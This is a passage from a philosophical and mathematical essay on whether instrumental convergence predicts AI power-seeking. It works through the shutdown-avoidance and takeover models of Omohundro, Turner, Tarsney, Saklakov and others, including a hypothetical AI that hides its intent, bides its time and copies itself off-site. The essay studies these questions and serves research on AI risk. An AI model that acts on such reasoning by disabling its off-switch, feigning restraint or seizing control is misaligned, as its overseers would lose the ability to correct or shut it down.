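# Can fixing an agent's horizon, its opposition and the reversibility of its choices in advance make instrumental convergence predictive?

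## What does instrumental convergence claim, and why is a restrained agent a problem for it?

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about capable agents, particularly artificial ones. It holds that some means, power above all, are useful for most final goals, and that most capable agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while a means, or instrumental goal, is something it values only because it helps with something else. For example, people who want very different things out of life mostly want some money. The thesis matters in the debate over AI risk because it seems to allow a forecast that a machine will probably want power, and may take it from people, even when nobody knows the machine's final goals.

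An agent that could try for more power and doesn't looks like evidence against instrumental convergence, but a defender of the thesis can reply that the agent is only waiting. If that reply is always available, we can't use the thesis to predict when an agent will try for more power.

### The statements of Omohundro and Bostrom

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It has this reason even though no programmer gave it a fear of death. Omohundro (2016) later reduced this argument to a single if-then statement in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the original paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any goal also gives a reason to collect space,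 time, matter and free energy, because these resources help with almost any goal.

He called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The "unless" makes the claim harder to refute. If a chess robot does nothing as its owner reaches to unplug it, one can always suppose that the drive was there and that the designers counteracted it.

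Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording. He wrote that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Power is not on the list by name, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of the proposed entries are ways of having or gaining it.

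Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the separate claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very clever machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes the resulting position as humble about a superintelligence's ends but not at all humble about its means. Even modest ends are supposed to lead to the same means. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use extra resources to check the count again and again, as long as it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters to it by using those resources.

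### Useful for most goals, and pursued by most agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the premise and conclusion of the inference in Bostrom's sentence. The premise, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The conclusion, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things. He gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His case therefore fits Goal Realization but not Goal Pursuit, at least when the pursuit takes the form of bank robbery.

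Thorstad adds that Goal Pursuit alone does not establish catastrophic risk, which also requires agents that will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent can seek resources without going that far, just as many people want a monthly salary but have no interest in ruling the world.

An agent that declines power is not evidence against Goal Realization, since the power might still have been very useful to it. Its restraint is evidence against Goal Pursuit, but one such agent is only weak evidence because Bostrom wrote of "many" agents, not all. Similarly, one healthy ninety-year-old smoker does little to undermine the claim that smoking shortens lives. A long run of restrained agents with varied goals should be stronger evidence. But Bostrom also warned that convergent reasons do not make behaviour easy to predict. An observer can expect an agent to use convergent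 means somehow without knowing which actions it will take, and those actions can include holding still for a while.

### The reply that the agent is waiting

Suppose an AI system manages a company's computers and has the passwords needed to copy itself to servers outside the company. For two years it makes no copies. A critic of instrumental convergence counts this as evidence against it. A defender answers that an early copy would have alerted the staff, who would have shut the system down. The defender also says that a system with long-range goals does better to earn trust first and act when nobody can stop it.

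Bostrom's paper already ends with a version of this answer. He imagines an agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible and serves people because that is the best way to get them. If it later expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom does state a condition for the turn, but the condition depends on what the agent expects, which an outside observer may have no way of knowing.

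The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the idea much further in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He argues that a hostile superintelligence, with no human lifespan to hurry it, could work its way into power grids, telecommunications, finance and health care, let people grow dependent on it, and make an openly hostile move only once resistance had become negligible. He presents this as a possibility that is hard to rule out. As a prediction, though, it has no date and no condition that anyone could check, so it fits ten years of good behaviour as well as thirty. The intermediate signs he describes don't help much to test it, because people would also come to depend on a harmless system that was good at running power grids.

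If a patient hostile system and a harmless one are equally likely to behave well for the next ten years, then ten years of good behaviour should not change anyone's opinion about which of the two they are dealing with. It is a mistake to treat that behaviour either as reassuring or as a sign of cunning.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no possible evidence could count against such stories. They criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks, in their view, the evidence that its title promises. The three run an AI company and so have a stake in the matter, but the logical point doesn't depend on who makes it. Putting numbers on the waiting reply is the best way to see how much freedom it has.

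### A chess machine in numbers

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting one step at a time. It specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also gives the agent a reward, a number that represents how much of its goal it achieves at that step.

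Take Omohundro's chess machine, and let one step be one game. The machine starts out on, with its operators in charge of the switch, and it has two actions:

- It can play. This pays 1, and after the game there is a 10% chance that the operators switch the machine off for good. That chance is the shutdown risk, p = 0.1.
- It can spend the step trying to disable the switch. This pays 0. If the attempt works, the machine plays undisturbed from the next step on and earns 1 per game for ever.

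Being off gives a reward of 0 and is an absorbing state, meaning one the agent can never leave. Permanent shutdown is the standard example of such a state.

Comparing the two actions requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a game now counts as 1, the next game as 0.9, and a game ten steps away as about 0.35. With γ = 0.5, the game ten steps away counts as about 0.001, so games more than a few steps away have little effect on the machine's choice. An endless run of undisturbed games starting now is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for a patient machine with γ = 0.9 and 2 for an impatient one with γ = 0.5.

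The agent in these models takes whichever action has the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, even odds of getting 10 or nothing have an expected value of 5. Tarsney makes the parallel assumption about expected utility, and calls it both the standard account of instrumental rationality and a substantive assumption.

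If the machine always plays, it gets 1 now and has a 90% chance of being in the same position one step later. The value V of always playing therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.9γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9γ). If the machine instead makes an attempt on the switch that is certain to work, it gives up one game, and the value is γ/(1 − γ). The table gives both values under four sets of assumptions. In the last row, a machine whose attempt fails goes back to ordinary play.

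| Discount factor γ | Chance the attempt works | If the attempt fails | Value of playing on | Value of trying | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | – | 5.26 | 9.00 | tries |
| 0.5 | 100% | – | 1.82 | 1.00 | plays on |
| 0.9 | 50% | off for good | 5.26 | 4.50 | plays on |
| 0.9 | 50% | back to play | 5.26 | 6.87 | tries |

The machine has the same goal in every row. The rows differ in how far ahead it looks, how strong its opponents are, and whether it can undo a failure. The reply that a restrained agent is only waiting does not specify any of these.

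If the machine keeps playing chess, an observer can't tell whether it is impatient, or patient but facing operators who would probably catch it going for the switch. If it does go for the switch, it could be patient with weak opponents, or patient with stronger opponents and a harmless way to fail. Someone who sets the values for patience, opposition and the harm of failure after watching can explain either behaviour and still assume the machine is trying to play as much chess as it can.

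Calling the machine's restraint "waiting" also assumes that its prospects will improve at some point, for example because its chance of success rises. Nothing in the table changes over time, so a machine that prefers to play on at the first game prefers it at every later game too. Anyone who says the machine is waiting therefore needs to say what will improve and when. Otherwise, they can always claim that the improvement will come just after the latest observation.

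Whether impatience or opposition restrains an agent depends on its situation. Impatience holds the chess machine back because the lost game comes now and the benefit comes later. Bostrom, too, allows that an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it discounted the future steeply. But he also describes an agent deciding whether to launch one more space probe a hundred million years from now. The agent would give up the resources for that probe about as far in the future as it would gain the benefit, so discounting shrinks both together and impatience gives it no reason to stop expanding. He adds that an agent that competes with others of similar strength, or arrives after they have claimed everything within reach, may find that trying to acquire more isn't worthwhile.

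### Writing the numbers down first

A specification here is a set of values for horizon, opposition and reversibility, written down before anyone observes the behaviour. Suppose someone records that the chess machine has γ = 0.9, a 10% shutdown risk and an attempt that is certain to work. Under the model, the machine should then go for the switch at the first game. If it plays ten games instead, something in the description is wrong, and revising γ to 0.5 afterwards does not make the prediction correct.

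A prediction has to rule out some outcomes. "The machine will try to disable the switch at some point, if conditions are right" is compatible with an attempt today, an attempt in forty years and no attempt at all, so even if it is true, it gives nobody a reason to prepare for one of these over the others.

The three quantities do not settle everything, because the table also takes the goal for granted. A machine that cared about its operators' wishes the way Thorstad cares about the rule of law might play on in all four rows. So when a specified prediction fails, the culprit could be the machine's goal, and a thesis about most goals can survive some failures of that kind. (The existing power-seeking theorems try to say what "most goals" amounts to.)

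A specification does replace vague words with quantities. Tarsney concludes that most agents that maximise expected utility will be tempted to seek near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very desirable or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. In the chess example, with γ = 0.9 and an attempt that is certain to work, "very desirable" means worth more than 9. Playing on is worth more than that when the risk of shutdown is below about 1.2% per game, so at those risks the machine should leave the switch alone, even with the same goal and discount factor.

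## What do the existing theorems predict, and where do they fall silent?

A claim about what most goals favour needs a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for Markov decision processes, the kind of model that described the chess machine. The paper treats a goal as a reward attached to each state and studies agents that act optimally, as the chess machine does. Its theorems compare the number of goals for which one action is optimal with the number for which a rival action is. This is useful to someone who knows the environment and nothing about the agent's goal, but much less useful to someone who wants to know when a particular agent will hold back.

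### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Their main example has eight states. The agent starts at a junction and makes a choice it can't take back. It can shut itself down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or it can go left or right into a room with an entrance and two inner states. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either inner state for as long as it likes, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after each visit.

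Turner and colleagues' measure of power, written POWER, is meant to capture how well an agent that starts in a given state could do on average over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is one way of assigning rewards to states, and V(s, γ) is the value an optimal agent with those rewards would get from state s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. With γ = 0.9, for example, the weights on the later steps add up to 9, so the factor is 1/9. Without the factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

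Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. From an inner state of the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two states, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. POWER in the left-hand room falls between these values. From the inner state where the agent can stay, it is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is below 2/3 because when the other inner state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every second step.

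POWER also depends on reversibility. When two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.01, so a patient agent loses almost no POWER by making a move it can undo in the next step.

### What "most goals" means

These numbers depend on which goals are averaged. If every goal rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore avoid relying on one set of goals. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" goals, compared with a rival, if at least as many of the shuffled versions strictly favour it as strictly favour the rival. This must hold for every starting assignment.

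The count is easy to do by hand for simple goals that put a reward of 1 on one of the eight states and 0 on the others. Going right is the best action for three of these goals, going left for three, and shutdown for one. The eighth goal puts the reward on the junction, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. Right and left tie at three goals each, which the definition allows.

There are 28 ways to place a reward of 1 on each of two states. At γ = 0.9, going right is the only best action in 10 of them, going left in 8, and shutting down in 7, a quarter of the total. Right and left tie in the other 3. Going right is the only best action more often than either alternative, but still in well under half of the cases, so "most" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English.

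The proof that at least as many goals favour right as left works by pairing each goal with the one produced by swapping the rewards of each state in the left-hand room and its counterpart on the right. An agent that strictly preferred left before the swap strictly prefers right afterwards, because it can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one. Each goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. Some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left, because the right-hand room also lets the agent stay in a state whose counterpart on the left it would have to leave.

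The general theorem applies to any choice between two actions where the futures available after one include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after the other. If the agent can't reach the states involved any other way, the action with the larger set of futures is optimal for most goals, in the sense just given, and tends to lead to more POWER. This holds at every discount factor. At γ = 0.5, right is still ahead for two rewarded states, with a count of 9 against 6 for left and 7 for shutdown, and 6 ties between right and left.

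Turner and colleagues note that few environments have the exact symmetry this theorem needs. Their result about shutdown applies more widely, but only to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run, the limiting case γ = 1. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one resting place when it can reach at least two others. Shutdown is one resting place, and an agent that keeps running can usually reach many others. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but not its usual score. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while fleeing leaves thousands of long-run patterns of play available, so fleeing is optimal for most reward functions.

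This result concerns where the agent ends up, not the route it takes. As they point out, a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still pass through the middle. Similarly, an agent could pass up a hundred chances to avoid shutdown and then take the last one without contradicting the theorem.

The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from people is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, studied this question experimentally in small grid worlds. When they added a second agent with goals independent of the first's, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. This is a reason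 to expect conflict over power even when the agents' goals are not hostile, though only in very simple worlds.

### The discount factor changes which action seeks power

In the theorem about keeping options open, the favoured action is the same for every discount factor, but in many other environments it depends on the discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) works out the cases at the two extremes of the discount factor.

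Near γ = 0, only the next step counts. If actions have deterministic results, the action that seeks the most POWER then leads to the state with the most immediate successors. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can enter a square with three exits or a corridor that leads to a station with trains to fifty towns. With random rewards as before, a very impatient agent seeks POWER by entering the square, which has a POWER of about 3/4. The corridor's is only about 1/2, because there is just one place to go next. A very patient agent that can settle in any town seeks POWER by entering the corridor, whose POWER is then about 0.98, while the square's is still 3/4 if the agent can only stay wherever its exits lead.

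Turner proves that when γ is exactly 1 and the agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action. Delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward to this agent, so its present position is at least as strong as any it could reach later. It can't expect to gain POWER by moving, and may lose some.

Depending on its discount factor, an agent that sits still for ever can count as seeking POWER as much as possible at every step. This is a precise version of the reply that a restrained agent is only waiting, and it has the same weakness. Unless a prediction that an agent will "seek POWER" includes the agent's discount factor, no one can tell whether moving or staying put would fulfil it.

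Seeking POWER can also conflict with doing what is best for one's goal. Turner describes a small environment where going right leads to more POWER than going up, but at γ = 0.12 and with one particular distribution of rewards, going up is optimal with a probability of about 91%. This can happen because POWER is an average. A few goals that benefit greatly from a state can raise its POWER a lot, but each still counts as only one goal in favour of going there.

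He also gives a case in which an agent takes the action with the most POWER at one state and the action with the least at the next, and compares it to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. Both steps are part of the same plan, but an observer who sees only one of them will think the agent is grabbing power or giving it up, depending on the step.

### Agents that come out of training

The agents people build are rarely optimal, and their goals are not chosen by shuffling. Turner extends the results to a wide range of other decision-making procedures and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by assuming that a trained agent has learned one of the goals compatible with its training rewards. They prove that,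 under their assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

This brings the theory closer to real systems, because it counts only goals that training could have produced. But many goals are compatible with the same training, and what counts as "likely" depends on how probable each of them is. A developer would therefore need to know something about how training selects among them.

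### Tarsney's rankings of power

Tarsney wanted results that did not depend on step-by-step rewards. His agent faces a decision tree with a finite number of final outcomes, and cares only about which outcome it gets. Each plan gives a lottery, or a probability for each outcome. To model ignorance about the agent's goal, he draws its utilities at random. He makes the weak assumptions that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all the outcomes.

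He then defines four ways in which option A can give an agent more power than option B.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | almost certainly chooses A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of every lottery in B, and others too | is at least as likely to choose A |
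| Permuted interiority | A's lotteries extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of B's | is more likely to choose A |

Money or computing power might give an agent more power in the sense of interiority, if it raises the chance of success whatever the agent is trying to do. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain this sort of power.

Permuted inclusion does not guarantee that an agent with random goals will probably take the option that offers more choice. In Tarsney's counterexample, the first option is a single lottery that gives outcomes X, Y and Z with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option offers more choice, but an agent will take it only if it prefers Y to X, and with random goals it is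 equally likely to prefer X to Y.

Most real choices fit none of the four relations, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure can both rank every pair of options and predict which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, rather like the choice between a veto and some extra votes. With three possible outcomes, the options are as follows:

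- The agent can remove one outcome, after which the other two have a 50% chance each.
- The agent can make one outcome likelier, giving it a 60% chance and leaving 20% for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please values two of the three outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. It prefers the veto, because removing the bad outcome gives it 1 for certain, while using the votes to make a good outcome likelier gives it 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It prefers the votes, because making the good outcome likelier gives it 0.6, while removing a bad one gives it 0.5. A random agent will therefore probably take the veto if most agents are easy to please, and the votes if most are hard to please. We can't tell from the idea of power which kind of agent is more common.

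A definite prediction becomes possible with a further assumption about the agents' goals. If each agent's utilities are rescaled so that its best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and the middle one m, then vetoing the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2, and making the best one likelier is worth 0.6 + 0.2m. The veto is worth more when m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 before rescaling, this is true for two-thirds of agents, who therefore choose the veto. This prediction depends on an assumption about how goals are distributed, which the thesis of instrumental convergence was supposed to do without.

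### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities of outcomes, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose the agent in the last example has a third option, which lets it pick any outcome and make it 95% likely, leaving a 2.5% chance for each of the others. The table shows what each option is worth to three agents.

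| Values of the three outcomes | Remove one | Make one likelier | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.963 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.950 |

The agents in the second and third rows disagreed about the veto and the votes, but both want near-absolute power. With the same random utilities as before, about 95% of agents want it. The exceptions are agents like the one in the first row. Their middle outcome is almost as good as their best, so a veto already gives them nearly everything. Tarsney's proviso covers such agents, whose prospects without great power are already very desirable.

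He therefore finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power. In a world with many strong competitors, where even the most powerful agents can't get close to such power and trying is risky, he thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative. The strength of the opposition thus affects both what the thesis predicts and how well it predicts. In the example, the agent was certain to get near-absolute power without having to give anything up, so the calculation is different for an agent that has to fight for it.

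### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He found no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

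The bias towards later choices needn't lead an agent to overpower people, even though it sounds like a bias towards power. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney offers a partial answer. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power in the sense of inclusion. The same goes for free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. He extends the argument more tentatively to general-purpose resources. These arguments restore some of Bostrom's list, but they work best for gains that require no sacrifice. They don't show that an agent would give up much for such gains or take them from someone else, and in those cases restraint becomes a serious alternative.

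Gallow also warns that one can define power so that its usefulness becomes a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, every agent has a use for it by definition. Tarsney replies that his theorems are elementary but not tautological, and that they also imply a willingness to take risks for power. The definition alone does not imply that an agent would accept some chance of disaster to gain a stronger position.

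### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to the counting of states. In the example with the two rooms, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

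With a reward of 1 on a single state, only one of the eight possible placements favoured shutdown. If Dreamland has ten states, ten of the 17 possible placements favour Dreamland.

A defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but Thorstad argues that designers could then easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown unattractive. If ten similar states shouldn't count for more than one, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

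I think the best reply is to defend the claim that the sheep-counting states are alike, on the grounds that one should count differences that are likely to matter for real goals. There are many such differences among the things a working agent could do in the world, and few among ways of counting sheep.

That keeps the conclusion about shutdown, but the conclusion now rests on an assumption about which goals agents have rather than on the number of states in the model.

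### Shuffled goals and actual goals

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down, because it acts on the values it has. It would have entered one of the rooms under many shuffled versions of those values.

The shuffled versions of an agent's values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values and train in reasonably good environments. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but he denies that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely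 to commit one.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar offer another answer by considering only goals compatible with training, which leaves out goals that training would have removed.

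The objection is right that the count isn't a probability for a particular trained system. But it doesn't refute the theorems or show that training produces safe goals. How much the objection matters depends on how closely training fixes what an agent wants in situations that didn't come up in training, and we can't learn that by counting permutations.

### What the theorems imply about an agent that holds back

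An agent that shuts itself down in the two-room example doesn't conflict with the theorem, because 7 of the 28 goals with two rewarded states favour shutdown. A long run of such agents would be stronger evidence against the theorem's prediction, but only if there were some reason to think their goals resembled a shuffled set. A thousand copies of one trained system would not meet that condition.

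The theorems are limited in a different way when applied to the chess machine. Its goal is known, so there are no alternative goals to count. Even if its goal were unknown, the theorem about keeping options open wouldn't apply, because it requires the futures after one action to include an exact relabelled copy of the futures after the other. Playing on carries a 10% risk of shutdown in each game, while an attempt on the switch carries an immediate 50% risk, and no relabelling of states turns one probability into the other. Turner and colleagues say that irregular probabilities like these can make the symmetry they need hard to find. An agent with opponents nearly always faces such probabilities.

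The theorems therefore describe tendencies across goals, but don't give a break-even value at which a particular agent would switch from restraint to takeover. Tarsney points to this gap at the end of his paper, where he writes that it would be most interesting to know how probable it is that an advanced agent would seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed.

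## How does the horizon decide whether an agent holds back?

To calculate a break-even value, we have to stop counting goals and model one agent whose goal we know, as with the chess machine. Two recent models do this, and in both the agent's discount factor helps determine whether it holds back. In one, patient agents take over and impatient ones show restraint, but in the other the impatient agents grab everything.

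### A model in which patient agents take over

The chess machine, when its attempt on the switch is certain to work, is a special case of the model that Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses to ask when an AI system would turn on the people in charge of it. At every step the agent has two options:

- It can show restraint. It earns a reward r for the step, and there is a chance p that people then switch it off for good.
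- It can take over. This always works, though attempts can fail in richer models. The agent loses the reward for that step and pays a further cost C, but from the next step on it earns r for ever with no risk of shutdown.

An agent that always shows restraint must survive each step to collect the next reward, so its expected return is r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). An agent that takes over at once has an expected return of −C + γr/(1 − γ). If we measure everything in units of one step's reward, r is 1.

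When takeover costs nothing beyond the lost step, C is 0 and the agent is indifferent if

γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is the break-even discount factor, 1/(1 + √p). It is about 0.91 for a shutdown risk of 1% per step and 0.76 for a risk of 10%. An agent with a higher discount factor takes over. An agent with a discount factor below 0.5 never does, even if it is certain to lose everything after the current step, because all its later rewards together are worth less to it than the one reward it would have to give up now.

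A takeover would probably cost more than one step's reward. Rearranging the comparison gives the highest cost that an agent would pay:

break-even C = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The table works this out for a shutdown risk of 1% per step.

| Discount factor γ | Value of restraint | Value of takeover at C = 0 | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.00 | none: the agent holds back even at C = 0 |
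| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.00 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 90.99 | 999.00 | 908.01 |

Patience has such a large effect because the value of takeover grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the value of restraint is bounded. If the risk of being switched off is 1% per step, an agent that holds back can expect to collect about 100 rewards, and restraint can't be worth more than that however patient the agent is.

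The agent in this model takes over at the first step or not at all. Suppose the value of takeover, V, is greater than the value of restraint, 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Then V is also greater than 1 + γ(1 − p)V, the value of collecting one more reward and taking over at the next step. Delay therefore makes the agent worse off, and the agent has nothing to learn by waiting. Saklakov notes that this result could change if waiting made takeover more likely to succeed or easier to carry out.

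Saklakov's model poses a problem for the reply that a restrained agent is only seeking power over a longer horizon. In the model, an agent with a longer horizon would have acted already. An agent that holds back at the first step is too impatient, is too safe under human control, or would lose too much by acting.

The discount factor matters here only because the agent gives up reward for the takeover before it benefits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which interfering with a shutdown button changes the chance that someone presses it and nothing else the agent cares about. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and the theorem doesn't include a discount factor. Similarly, if the chess machine could disable its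 switch without missing a game, the attempt would be worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than playing on is worth for any γ above 0, so even a very impatient machine would make the attempt.

Anyone who states a discount factor also has to state the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one. That delay is ten weeks if a step is a day, and most of a lifetime if a step is a year. The shutdown risk is also per step, and a takeover keeps the agent from its work for one step. Changing the step length without adjusting the discount factor and the shutdown risk therefore changes both the agent and its situation.

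### Do almost all goals favour takeover?

Saklakov also makes a much broader claim in his Proposition 1, that for almost all reward functions a misaligned agent has a positive incentive to take over sooner or later. A misaligned agent here is one whose goals include no objection to harming or disempowering people. The only exceptions he allows are agents that perversely prefer to be shut down.

His own examples contradict this. He works through six cases, and in all of them the agent earns 1 for each step that it runs and 0 once it is off, so it certainly doesn't prefer shutdown. Takeover is the better choice in only two of the six:

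- With γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, the agent takes over at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 50.
- With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it takes over at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 5.
- With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, it holds back at a cost of 1 and also when takeover is free.

In the last of these cases, the agent would lose a third of a reward by taking over, which is a quarter of what restraint is worth to it. Saklakov labels this agent roughly indifferent, although elsewhere he counts an advantage of 5% as significant.

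The proof sketch relies on theorems by Turner and colleagues, which Saklakov reads as showing that goals that don't favour avoiding shutdown have a vanishingly small probability. Their result is weaker, because it covers only "most" goals, and their definition of "most" allows a tie. It also assumes that γ is exactly 1, which Saklakov's model excludes. Turner and colleagues left the question of what is optimal just below 1 to future work.

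An agent can also prefer to keep running and still decide against a takeover, because it would have to give up more than the extra running time is worth. Similarly, most people don't want their house to burn down, but they won't buy insurance if it's too expensive.

Saklakov proves that for any shutdown risk above zero and any finite cost, the agent takes over if its discount factor is above some threshold below 1. This is much closer to a prediction than Proposition 1 because it specifies the quantity the answer depends on. But this threshold can be very close to 1. At a 1% risk and a cost of about 908, for example, it is 0.999.

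The specification has to include the cost C as well as the discount factor, because a high enough C fits any case of restraint, whatever the discount factor. Saklakov represents an aligned agent, one that objects to harming or disobeying people, by making C so large that takeover is never worthwhile. C then includes the agent's values as well as practical losses such as damage and lost time.

### A model in which patient agents hold back

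*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts from an agent that is much harder to stop. This superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that people produce. In the case most relevant here, it has no rivals, people can't punish it, and they have nowhere to flee.

At each step this agent can grab all the zinc or take a moderate share, which Thompson calls taxing. A moderate share leaves people enough that producing is still worthwhile. If the agent grabs everything, people have less reason to produce, and Thompson assumes that the agent's income stays lower from then on. He adds that the grab could destroy some of the labour and equipment needed for production. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments, in which an autocrat with a secure hold on a country does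 better by taxing it than by looting it.

Let S be what the agent gets by grabbing everything, T what it gets from a moderate share, and s what it gets at each step after a grab, with S > T > s. Thompson writes the discount factor as δ. A moderate share at every step is worth T/(1 − δ), while grabbing everything now is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The agent prefers moderation if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

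Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and therefore

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

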